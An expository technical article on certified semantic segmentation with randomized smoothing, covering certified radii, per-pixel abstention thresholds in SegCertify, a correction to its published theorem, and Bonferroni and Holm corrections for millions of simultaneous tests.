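# Certified semantic segmentation and collective robustness certificates for many simultaneous predictions

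## Many labels from one input, and how a single label is certified

Certified semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image and proves, for as many pixels as possible, that no small change to the image would alter the pixel's label. In semantic segmentation, a standard computer vision task, a neural network assigns each pixel a class, such as road, car or pedestrian. Engineers use it in self-driving cars, and medical researchers use it to outline organs and tumours. The proofs matter because changes to the input that no person would notice can greatly alter a neural network's output.

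A segmentation model is a function f: Xᴺ → Yᴺ from N pixels to N labels, where X is the set of possible colours and Y is the set of classes. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes often used in work on certified segmentation, has 19 classes and images of 1024 × 2048 pixels, so a model assigns about 2.1 million labels per image.

Node classification also assigns many labels to one input. The input is a graph, a set of N nodes with links between them, and each node gets one label. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) represents the graph as two tables of zeros and ones, one for the nodes' features and one for the links. In Citeseer, a common test graph, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, and each label is the paper's subject.

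An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to change the model's output. In an image, the attacker slightly raises or lowers colour values. In a graph, the attacker switches entries in the tables, for example to add a link or delete a feature. The perturbation budget is the total change allowed.

Segmentation models without a defence are very fragile. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, attacked a network that labels 95.3% of Cityscapes pixels correctly. Colour values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255. When the attack could move each value by at most a quarter of one such grey level, accuracy fell to about 7%, and at half a level it fell to 0.2%. (Changes this small would vanish if someone saved the image in whole grey levels, but at one full level, which an image file can store, accuracy rounded to zero.)

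Training on attacked images helps, but it is hard to know how much. Matyasko and colleagues compared six attacks on a Cityscapes network trained this way. At a perturbation of half a grey level, the network labelled 42.2% of pixels correctly under the weakest attack and 26.2% under the strongest. These results don't show how accurate the network would be under an attack that wasn't tested.

A certificate removes this dependence on the attack by proving that a label stays the same for every input within some distance of the given one. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) that certificates are sound but not complete, meaning that a certified label is stable but an uncertified one may be stable too.

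Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, sort the methods for obtaining such proofs into formal verification, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing. Formal verification works out what the network's layers can do to every permitted input. The computation this requires grows so quickly that the leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit on how fast the output can change with the input, so certifying them takes almost no extra computation. Massena and colleagues certify Cityscapes images about 600 times faster than smoothing does, with comparable guarantees, but the network has to be designed and trained for that purpose. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture,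 and much of the theory of certifying many labels together builds on it.

### Randomized smoothing for one label

The standard form of the method, for a model with a single output, comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from an ordinary network, the base model f, and builds from it a smoothed model g. To label an input x, one makes many copies of x, adds fresh random noise to each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the label that comes up most often. The noise is Gaussian: every input value receives its own independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In symbols,

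g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Let p be the probability of that most frequent label. If p is greater than 1/2, then g returns the same label for every input at a distance of less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

from x. R is the certified radius. The distance is the ℓ2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ goes back from a probability to z. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, a bare majority certifies nothing. Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) about 2.33.

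With p = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) use these values on Cityscapes in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, and return a pixel's label only if its share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ of 0.75.

The formula looks too simple for a statement about a network with millions of weights. It works because it assumes the worst about the network. Suppose the only known fact about f is that it gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x. An attacker now moves x by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves along with it, and the share of A may fall. To find out how far, Cohen and colleagues look for the base model that would lose the most votes. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best possible statistical test, shows that this worst model divides the input space by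 a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move its share of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and every other model with the same p keeps at least that much. The label survives while this share is above 1/2, which is the same as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the worked case, the share starts at 0.75. A change of size 0.05 can lower it to 0.68 at worst, and a change of 0.10 to 0.61. A change of 0.1686 can lower it to one half, so the proof covers only changes smaller than that.

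The bound is also tight. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base model with a flat boundary and the same p whose smoothed label changes. Real networks rarely have this worst-case boundary, so their labels may well hold beyond R, but the votes at x alone are not enough to prove it.

For a fixed p, R grows with σ, but p usually falls as σ grows because more noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that a smoothed model with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly, and that 49% were both correct and certified at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.00, only 44% were correct, but 12% were both correct and certified at radius 3.0. The theorem holds for any base model, but a network trained only on clean images tends to do badly on noisy ones, so p is low and the radius is small or zero. Cohen and colleagues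 therefore trained the base model on images with the same amount of noise.

For graphs, where the entries are zeros and ones, the noise flips entries at random and the radius is measured by the number of flipped entries. The voting and worst-case reasoning still apply.

### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, because that would require the network's output for every possible draw of the noise, so in practice p is estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues draw two batches of noisy copies. In their experiments, they use the first batch, of 100 copies, only to guess the leading label, and then count how often that label appears in a fresh batch of 100,000. Using the same copies for both steps would tend to overstate p, because the label was chosen for appearing most often in those copies.

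The observed share of votes is uncertain, so the formula uses a lower confidence bound on p instead, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of this kind. If 790 out of 1,000 copies agree, the bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.75, and the radius is computed from 0.75 rather than 0.79. If the bound does not exceed 1/2, the procedure abstains, meaning it returns no label.

Here α is the accepted probability of error, and 1 − α is the confidence level. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a label and a radius that do not hold. This chance comes entirely from the random draw of the noise, so an attacker cannot raise it, provided that the defender draws new noise for every input and the attacker does not know the draw when choosing the perturbation.

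Sampling also limits the certifiable radius. Even if all n copies agree, the bound on p is only α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At α = 0.001, a thousandfold increase from 100 to 100,000 copies raises this ceiling only from about 1.5σ to about 3.8σ.

Certifying a single label takes considerable computation. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that rate, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE*, the 50,000 images of the standard test set would take more than 1,500 hours. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses 2,000 network runs per image as its baseline, while *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives 10,000 to 100,000 as the usual number for tight bounds.

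Two recent methods avoid most of this sampling but give a slightly weaker guarantee, which holds on average over many inputs rather than for each one separately. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares in one run, and come within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy that sampling gives. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 50 runs to choose the label and a single run in place of the certification step. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, their method approves 56% of images, while full smoothing certifies 70%. Both methods handle only one label per image.

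In segmentation, running the network on one noisy copy of a street scene gives a vote on every pixel's label, so certifying 2.1 million labels takes no more copies than certifying one, at the same confidence for each label. However, each run takes more compute than one that predicts a single label, and the statistical analysis has to handle every pixel.

### What a radius of 0.17 amounts to

A radius is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the input. In this work colour values lie between 0 and 1, so one grey level is 1/255. A colour image of 1024 × 2048 pixels has three values per pixel, or about 6.3 million in all. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1686 who spreads the change evenly over the image can move each value by 0.1686/√(6.3 million), or about 0.02 of a grey level. The same budget allows a change of about 4 grey levels in each of 100 values, or 43 grey levels in a single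 value.

Spreading the change evenly over all input values shows how weak the guarantee is against attacks that cap the change to each value. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general rule that with d input values, an ℓ2 radius R covers all changes of up to R/√d per value and possibly nothing larger. The attack by Matyasko and colleagues changed values by up to a quarter of a grey level. Over a full-size Cityscapes image, changes of that size have an ℓ2 norm of about 2.5, roughly fifteen times the certified radius. Shifting the camera or rotating the picture normally produces a change with a much larger norm still.

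A certificate at radius 0.17 still rules out every attack of smaller ℓ2 size on the labels it covers, including a change of 40 grey levels to any single input value and attacks not yet invented.

### Stable does not mean correct

A certificate guarantees that a label stays the same for nearby inputs, but the label may still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that ignores its input and gives one fixed class a probability of 0.75 everywhere. Every input then receives a certificate, and with σ = 0.25 the radius would be the same 0.17. A segmentation model that labelled every pixel "road" would also receive a certificate for every pixel. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of labels that are both correct and certified. They can measure it only on test data with known correct labels.

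The input that reaches the model may already have been tampered with. Cullen and colleagues rightly object that a certificate cannot reveal this, since a manipulated image can also have a certified wrong label. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe how the certificate can still be of some use. The defender runs it on the image as received. If an attacker moved the clean image by less than the certified radius R, both images get the same label, so the attack had no effect on that label. However, the certificate cannot check whether the attacker stayed within R, and if the model was wrong about the clean image, it is equally wrong about the received one.

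For ℓ2 changes, the two directions are the same because the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. In a graph, they can differ. If the attacker can only add links, the defender has to certify against deletions, because deleting the added links restores the clean graph.

The theorem concerns the ideal vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system has only a finite sample. In the worked case, a perturbation of size 0.16, just inside the radius, can lower the leading label's share from 0.75 to 0.51. The ideal vote still gives the same label, but a system using a few hundred noisy copies will often fail to confirm it and will abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this to force abstentions.

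Certifying many labels instead of one raises two problems. First, if each of the 2.1 million labels of a Cityscapes image had its own error probability of 0.001, about 2,100 of them could carry false certificates on average. A method therefore has to ensure with high confidence that all N certificates hold at once, without giving up most of them. Second, counting the labels with a large enough radius treats each label as if it faced its own attack. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the attacker must choose a single perturbed input for all the outputs. One such input might break every vulnerable label, or the perturbation budget used on some labels might leave too little for the rest.

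## Abstaining on individual pixels

Almost every photograph contains pixels whose label changes from one noisy copy to the next. A typical example is a pixel on the outline of a car, which is labeled car in some copies and road in others because noise slightly shifts the predicted edge. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev consider two direct ways of extending smoothing from one label to a whole label map, and reject both because a single unstable pixel can make either one fail.

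### Two direct approaches

The joint approach treats the complete label map as one class. An image of four pixels, each with 19 possible labels, then has 19⁴ = 130,321 possible classes. The procedure for a single label applies unchanged and needs only one statistical test. However, two noisy copies count as votes for the same class only if they agree on every pixel.

The individual approach certifies each of the N pixels separately, using the same noisy copies of the image for all of them, and reports the smallest of the N radii as the radius of the image. If the procedure abstains on one pixel, it abstains on the whole image. It also runs N tests, each with its own chance of error.

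In an invented image of three pixels, smoothed with σ = 0.25, the leading labels have shares of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80. If the pixels vary independently, all three leading labels appear together in 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.80 = 77% of the copies, and the joint approach gives a radius of 0.18. The individual approach gives 0.21, the radius of the weakest pixel.

Adding a fourth pixel on the edge of a car, with a share of 0.52, lowers the joint share to 40%. This is no longer a majority, so the joint approach certifies nothing. Dropping the independence assumption hardly helps, because the full map can never appear more often than its least stable label. The individual approach gives a radius of 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.52), or about 0.01. In practice it would probably abstain on the whole image, because 520 votes out of 1,000 are not enough to confirm a majority at α = 0.001.

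A real street scene has 2.1 million pixels instead of four. Even if each pixel's label deviated in just one noisy copy in a million, independently of the others, the full label map would appear in only 12% of the copies.

### A threshold for each pixel

Fischer and colleagues let the model leave pixels without a label. Let cᵢ be the leading label of pixel i and pᵢ(x) its share in the ideal vote over all possible noise. The thresholded model is

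gᵢ^τ(x) = cᵢ if pᵢ(x) > τ, and ∅ otherwise,

where ∅ means "no answer" and the threshold τ is at least 1/2 and less than 1. The defender fixes τ in advance.

The radius follows from the formula for a single label. On its own, pixel i would have the radius σΦ⁻¹(pᵢ). Since Φ⁻¹ increases with its argument, every pixel with pᵢ > τ has a radius of its own greater than

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

R is therefore a valid radius for all labelled pixels at once, however many there are. For the four pixels above, two choices of τ give these results:

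| Pixel | Share of leading label | Own radius | Output at τ = 0.75 (R = 0.17) | Output at τ = 0.95 (R = 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 0.99 | 0.58 | road | road |
| Side of a car | 0.97 | 0.47 | car | car |
| Distant pavement | 0.80 | 0.21 | pavement | no answer |
| Edge of the car | 0.52 | 0.01 | no answer | no answer |

The certificate now leaves out the unstable pixel, so that pixel no longer spoils the result. As Schuchardt and colleagues describe it, the method still certifies each output independently and abstains more often to avoid bad ones. It doesn't use the fact that all pixels belong to the same attacked image. It also understates the robustness of the stable pixels. For example, the road pixel has a radius of 0.58 when certified alone but receives only 0.17 here.

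A higher τ gives a larger radius and more abstentions. At τ = 1/2 the radius is zero, and as τ approaches 1 the radius grows without limit but almost every pixel loses its label. A user who wants protection against a perturbation budget ε can set τ = Φ(ε/σ). For σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, τ is 0.84.

A higher τ also requires more noisy copies. Even when all copies agree on a pixel, a single test at α = 0.001 needs 25 of them to confirm a share above 0.75, 135 for 0.95 and 688 for 0.99. Raising σ also enlarges R but, like raising τ, usually leaves more pixels without a label.

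### What an attack can do to a labelled pixel

Fischer and colleagues state their theorem as an equality. If the thresholded model labels pixel i at x, then

gᵢ^τ(x + δ) = gᵢ^τ(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R.

Taken literally, this is too strong. The proof applies the theorem of Cohen and colleagues to each labelled pixel, but that theorem covers the smoothed model without a threshold. It guarantees that cᵢ is still the most likely label at x + δ, but not that the share of cᵢ is still above τ. If the share has fallen below τ, the thresholded model abstains.

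A one-dimensional input is enough to show the failure. Suppose the base model returns label A below a fixed boundary and label B above it, and the boundary lies 0.2104 above x. With σ = 0.25, the share of A at x is Φ(0.2104/0.25) = 0.80. This exceeds τ = 0.75, so the thresholded model returns A, with R = 0.1686. If an attacker adds 0.1686 to the input, the boundary is only 0.0418 away, and the share of A falls to Φ(0.0418/0.25), or about 0.57. A still has the majority, but the thresholded model returns no answer. The share of A already falls to 0.75 after a shift of 0.0418, about a quarter of the supposedly safe distance, and the model stops answering beyond that point.

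The equality appears in the 2021 conference version and in the authors' slides, and the publisher's record contains no correction. Later papers repeat it unchanged, including *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

The guarantee that does hold is slightly weaker. For every labelled pixel and every change of size up to R, the thresholded model returns either the same label or no answer. The worst-case formula for a single label proves it. After the change, the share of cᵢ is at least

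Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − R/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

which is greater than 1/2 because pᵢ > τ. Every other label then has a share below 1/2, so none of them can exceed τ.

The same argument works from the attacked image back to the clean one. If the thresholded model returns label B on the attacked image, then B had a majority on the clean image. So at a pixel where the model abstained on the clean image, an attacker within R can only make it return a label that already had a majority there. If no label had a majority, the attacker cannot make the model return any label.

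Ruling out abstention as well takes a larger share at the start. The share must still exceed τ after a change of size R, which requires

pᵢ > Φ(2Φ⁻¹(τ)).

For τ = 0.75, the required share is about 0.91. In the four-pixel image, the road and car pixels meet this condition, so no attack within R can remove their labels. The pavement pixel, at 0.80, could lose its label. For τ = 0.95, the required share is 0.9995, and confirming that for even one pixel takes about 14,000 copies that all agree. Accepting a shorter distance takes less computation. A label provably stays in place for changes smaller than the pixel's own radius minus R, which for the car pixel at τ = 0.75 is 0.47 − 0.17 = 0.30.

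Another way to repair the theorem is to use τ only to decide which pixels to certify, and to label the attacked image by simple majority. The equality then holds because a certified pixel has the same majority label at x and x + δ. However, the attacked image's unstable pixels also get labels, with nothing to mark them as unstable.

Cohen and colleagues had noticed the related problem for single labels and suggested proving a version of their theorem in which the leading label keeps a margin. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, applied a similar idea to the scores a network gives its classes, computing a radius within which the smoothed score is sure to stay above a chosen value.

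The algorithm and the published certified accuracies, which count labels on the clean image, need no change, but the accuracies mean something different. If 80% of pixels are both correct and certified, an attacker within R cannot make any of those labels wrong, but may be able to change many of them to "no answer".

### Two reasons for a missing label

Fischer and colleagues' SegCertify procedure approximates the ideal thresholded model by sampling. As in certification of a single label, it guesses each pixel's label from a first batch of noisy copies of the image and counts votes for that label in a fresh batch. If a test cannot confirm that the guessed label's share exceeds τ, it abstains on that pixel.

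A pixel may fail the test because its true share is at or below τ. The ideal model would also abstain there, and more copies cannot help. A pixel whose true share is above τ may also fail because there are too few copies to show it. Suppose the true share is 0.80 and τ is 0.75. With 100 copies, a single test at α = 0.001 requires 89 votes, which this pixel gets only about once in 80 attempts. It passes about three times in four with 1,000 copies and almost always with 2,000. Testing millions of pixels together makes the requirement stricter, though the Holm correction can relax it slightly.

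The first batch can also produce a wrong guess. If the ideal model would have labelled the pixel, the wrong guess only causes an abstention, because the true leading label has more than half the votes, which leaves the guessed label with less than half and unable to pass the test.

With probability at least 1 − α, every pixel that SegCertify labels in an image gets the same label from the ideal thresholded model. When this holds, sampling can only make the labelled area smaller than the ideal model's.

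The output is "no answer" in both cases, but the vote counts help to distinguish them. A pixel with 80 votes out of 100 may well pass with more copies, but one with 45 almost certainly will not. The second pixel needs a base model that is more robust to noise, a lower τ with its smaller radius, or a coarser label such as "vehicle" if the votes are split between car and truck.

### Why abstentions gather at object boundaries

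In the street scene that Fischer and colleagues use as an illustration, the model abstains where several classes meet. To see why in a simplified case, suppose noise shifts the predicted edge between road and pavement from copy to copy, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. A pixel at distance d from the edge's average position then keeps its label in a share Φ(d/3) of the copies. The model therefore abstains on pixels within about 2 pixels of the edge on either side at τ = 0.75, and within about 5 pixels at τ = 0.95. A pole four pixels wide whose edges move in this way loses all its labels even at the lower threshold.

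Abstention is also common away from boundaries. On Cityscapes, Anani and colleagues found that SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels and 5.1% of the others, or 7.3% overall. These rates imply that boundary pixels make up roughly 15% of the image and 40% of the abstentions. Many of the rest come from classes that the network confuses under noise. Anani and colleagues report that votes fluctuate most often between labels such as building and vegetation in street scenes, and floor and ground in another dataset.

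### What a user can do with "no answer"

Massena and colleagues count every abstention as an error when they compare methods, because a missing label hampers any system that relies on the segmentation. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) calls abstained pixels a key limitation of the technique. Counting abstentions as errors is fair if the system needs a label for every pixel, but too harsh if it can act safely without some of them.

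A self-driving car could treat every pixel where the model abstains as not drivable. An attacker limited to radius R might then remove "road" labels and make the car brake needlessly. But the attacker could not make the model return "road" for a pixel unless "road" already had a majority on the clean image. This follows from the backward argument above and, with sampling, holds with probability at least 1 − α. The network may still mistake an obstacle for road on the clean image.

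Other systems hand the unanswered cases to a fallback, such as a human operator or a second sensor. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) warns that an attacker can overload this fallback. Its attacks tamper with the training data or the model so that a hidden trigger later forces the certified model to abstain. Tests on ordinary inputs will therefore understate how much the fallback may have to handle, and it must be able to carry the system's full load. The paper also calls for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force abstention. For small changes to the image, the stricter condition pᵢ > Φ(2Φ⁻¹(τ)) provides such a guarantee. In the ideal thresholded model, the pixels that meet it keep their labels, so only the others can end up without an answer. This guarantee does not protect against tampering with the training.

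A user may also want to fill the gaps, for instance to display a complete map. Two obvious choices are the majority label and the label of the nearest certified pixel. Neither label is certified for the pixel it fills, so a careful system would keep filled pixels marked as uncertified. Copying from neighbours is riskier, because an attacker who forces abstention on a few certified pixels also changes which labels the system copies.

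## Controlling errors over millions of simultaneous tests

SegCertify runs a statistical test for each of the 2,097,152 pixels of a full-size Cityscapes image. The small error probabilities of these tests can add up, so SegCertify keeps the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false certificate in the image, at or below α.

### The test for one pixel

Suppose the first batch of noisy copies suggests the label "road" for some pixel, and let p be the true share of road votes over all possible noise. The null hypothesis is p ≤ τ, in which case the pixel should get no label. The alternative is p > τ. If v of the n copies in the second batch vote for road, the one-sided binomial p-value is the probability of v or more votes when p is exactly τ:

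p-value = Σ (n choose j) τʲ(1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = v, …, n.

Using τ for p is cautious, because a smaller p would make that many votes even less likely. With n = 100 and τ = 0.75, 89 votes give a p-value of about 0.0004, and 98 votes give 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The test rejects the null hypothesis, and the pixel gets its label, when the p-value is at or below a chosen level. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, which here means issuing a false certificate. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a type II error, which here means abstaining needlessly. The guarantee covers only type I errors, so a procedure that abstained on every pixel would satisfy it.

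False certificates tend to go to pixels whose true share is just under τ. A pixel with a true share of 0.75 gets 98 or more votes out of 100 about 600 times as often as a pixel with a share of 0.70. The true radius of a falsely certified pixel is therefore probably just a little shorter than the stated radius.

### SegCertify line by line

The algorithm in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* takes a base model, an image, the noise level σ, two sample sizes n₀ and n, the threshold τ, and the error probability α.

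1. Run the base model on n₀ noisy copies and count the votes for each class at every pixel.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count again.
3. At every pixel, take the class with the most votes in the first batch as the guess.
4. Read off how many votes that guess has in the second batch.
5. Compute the pixel's p-value from this number, n and τ.
6. Pass α and all N p-values to a multiple-testing correction, which decides which null hypotheses to reject.
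7. Replace the guess by "no answer" wherever the correction does not reject.
8. Set R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) and return the label map together with R.

The same procedure works for prediction and certification because both depend on which shares exceed τ. A user who wants faster predictions can choose a larger α and a smaller n.

The second batch is fresh because, as with a single label, the leader of the first batch may be ahead by chance. Suppose road and pavement each have a true share of 0.50 at a pixel. Whichever class leads after 100 copies will still have about 54 votes on average. Testing the leader on those same copies would double the chance of a false certificate at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.75 the increase would be tiny, because a second class with a share of at most 0.25 practically never gets 98 votes. But a fresh batch makes the test valid at every τ and takes little extra compute, since Fischer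 and colleagues used only 10 copies for the guesses on real images.

Step 5 also differs from certifying a single label, which uses a confidence interval to find the largest share that the votes can support. SegCertify only has to show that the share exceeds a fixed τ. The p-value of this test is extremely small for a stable pixel, and a correction such as Holm's can use very small p-values at some pixels to make the test easier to pass at others.

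### Bonferroni's correction

The simplest correction uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities. Testing each pixel at level α/N keeps this sum at or below α. For the Cityscapes image and α = 0.001, the level is 0.001/2,097,152, or about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a pixel then needs 98 votes, because 97 votes give a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is still too large. A single test at α = 0.001 would need only 89 votes.

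Correcting for many tests makes it harder for each pixel to pass, as the four pixels in the earlier example show. With 100 copies, a pixel needs 98 votes. The road pixel, with a true share of 0.99, gets them in 92% of attempts, but the pixel on the side of the car, at 0.97, does so in only 42%. With 1,000 copies, the requirement is 831 votes, and both pixels almost always reach it. The distant pavement pixel, at 0.80, passes less than 1% of the time with 1,000 copies, though it would pass three times in four if it were the only pixel tested. It needs roughly 4,000 copies to pass reliably.

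### Holm's correction

Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), the next with α/(N − 2), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Every pixel before that point gets its label. These thresholds are never lower than Bonferroni's, so Holm certifies at least as many pixels.

Because vote counts are whole numbers, many pixels have the same p-value. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, note that the order within a tie does not matter, since the procedure rejects either all of the tied hypotheses or none. Holm's procedure can therefore go through the image in blocks, starting with the pixels that have 100 votes, then those with 99, and so on. For n = 100 and τ = 0.75, the blocks are as follows.

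| Votes out of 100 | p-value | Share of pixels that must already have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | none |
| 97 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 77.4% |
| 96 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 97.3% |
| 95 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.6% |

If 80% of an image's pixels have at least 98 votes, Holm also labels the pixels with 97. If only 70% have at least 98, Holm and Bonferroni give the same results.

Fischer and colleagues found that replacing Holm with Bonferroni on real Cityscapes images raised abstentions by at most about 0.3 percentage points in most settings, and by 1.7 points when the network combined several image sizes. They attribute the small effect to true shares that lie far from τ. They still recommend Holm because the correction takes only about a tenth of a second. Schuchardt and colleagues also call Holm strictly better, but they use Bonferroni for their own certificates, as do Anani and colleagues.

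### Why shared noise does no harm

The votes at all pixels come from the same noisy images, so the tests are not independent. If one draw of the noise favours "road" at one pixel, it probably favours it at neighbouring pixels too. Holm's guarantee holds despite this dependence.

Let m be the number of pixels whose null hypothesis is true. Suppose Holm certifies at least one of them, and let the first such pixel be at position j in the sorted list. The j − 1 pixels before it all have false null hypotheses, of which there are only N − m, so j − 1 ≤ N − m. The level at position j, α/(N − j + 1), is therefore at most α/m. A false certificate thus requires at least one of the m true null hypotheses to have a p-value of α/m or less. Each does so with probability at most α/m, so by the union bound the probability of any false certificate is at most m × α/m = α.

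The Bonferroni correction does not require independent tests, because the union bound holds for any events, dependent or not. Dependence can make the bound loose but not invalid. In the extreme case where all N pixels vote identically, the N tests are effectively one test, and the true error rate is α/N instead of α.

Resampling methods try to be less conservative than the Bonferroni bound by estimating from the data how the tests vary together. They redraw the noisy copies many times and recompute every p-value. Fischer and colleagues rule this out for large N. A single round on a Cityscapes image would require recounting 210 million labels (100 label maps of 2.1 million pixels each), and estimating an error rate of one in a thousand takes thousands of rounds. Šidák's correction assumes that the tests have no negative dependence, and at α = 0.001 it would raise Bonferroni's per-test level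 by only 0.05%.

### The limit set by unanimous votes

The best result a pixel can achieve is n votes out of n, with a p-value of τⁿ. If even this exceeds α/N, no pixel can pass:

τⁿ ≤ α/N, or equivalently n ≥ (ln(1/α) + ln N) / ln(1/τ).

Holm can't help here, because its first comparison uses the same level α/N, and if that one fails the procedure stops. The smallest usable numbers of copies at α = 0.001 are:

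| τ | R at σ = 0.25 | One label alone | 2,097,152 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 66 | 204 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 135 | 419 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 688 | 2,136 |

The highest usable τ is about 0.81 with 100 copies, 0.93 with 300 and 0.958 with 500. Fischer and colleagues plotted certified accuracy against radius for 300 copies. Accuracy fell gently up to τ = 0.92 and then dropped suddenly, because above the 0.93 limit even a pixel labelled correctly in every copy cannot be certified. At τ = 0.92, a pixel needs 299 of the 300 votes under Bonferroni, so the gentle decline up to that point means that most pixels in a street scene keep the same label in almost every noisy copy.

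*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes the same effect for single labels. Published curves of certified accuracy often end in a sharp drop caused by the limited number of copies, not by the network.

The formula also shows that correcting for two million tests requires only moderately more copies, because N enters through its logarithm. Since ln(1/α) is 6.9 and ln N is 14.6, the full image needs about three times as many copies as one label. Doubling the number of pixels at τ = 0.95 adds only about 14 copies. Fischer and colleagues call the correction prohibitive for the naive method, which certifies every pixel individually, and Massena and colleagues repeat in 2025 that this method needs too many samples. It needs so many mainly because it may not leave out the weakest pixels. Showing that a share of 0.52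 exceeds one half takes about 6,000 copies for a single label and about 23,000 at Bonferroni's level. Once the model can abstain on such pixels, the correction requires a manageable number of extra copies.

### Experiments with an artificial model

Fischer and colleagues tested the procedures in 2021 on artificial data, where the true shares are known. The input has 100 components and two classes. The base model is an oracle that gives the right label with probability 1 − γ on 99 components and 1 − 5γ on the remaining one. All methods use 100 copies for the guess and 100 for the test, with α = 0.001. SegCertify uses τ = 0.75.

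Treating the whole label map as one class fails almost as soon as γ rises above zero. The individual method certifies all components or none, and it certifies none once there is too little evidence from the votes that the bad component's share exceeds one half. SegCertify certifies gradually fewer components as γ rises. With 1,000 copies in each batch, it certifies nearly all of them, even at γ = 0.1.

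The gradual loss among the 99 good components comes from the test itself. With 100 components, Bonferroni requires 93 votes out of 100. A component with a 5% error rate reaches this in 87% of attempts, and one with a 10% error rate in only 21%. The paper attributes the loss mainly to wrong guesses in the first batch, but this cannot be right for these components, because an oracle that is correct at least 90% of the time almost never loses a vote among 100 copies.

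A second experiment has no bad component, fixes γ at 0.05 and α at 0.1, and increases N. As N grows, both versions of SegCertify certify a smaller share of components, and Holm's lead over Bonferroni widens. The paper states that this experiment uses 1,000 copies, but at τ = 0.75 that many should produce no decline, because a component would collect about 950 votes and about 820 are enough even for a million components. The reported pattern fits 100 copies. With 100 copies and a million components, Bonferroni requires 96 votes, which 44% of the components reach. Because that many components pass, Holm can also accept those with 95 votes, which raises its share to 62%.

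### Allowing a few errors

A user may be willing to accept a few false certificates to get more labels. The k-family-wise error rate is the probability of k or more type I errors, so k = 1 gives the ordinary family-wise error rate. Lehmann and Romano show that testing each of the N hypotheses at level kα/N keeps the k-family-wise error rate at or below α. The expected number of false rejections is then at most N × kα/N = kα, so by Markov's inequality the probability of k or more is at most kα/k = α. This argument does not require the tests to be independent either.

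For the Cityscapes image with 100 copies, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, the effect on the required votes is:

| False certificates tolerated | Level for each test | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 98 |
| up to 20 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 97 |
| up to 2,097 (0.1% of pixels) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 94 |
| up to 20,971 (1% of pixels) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 93 |

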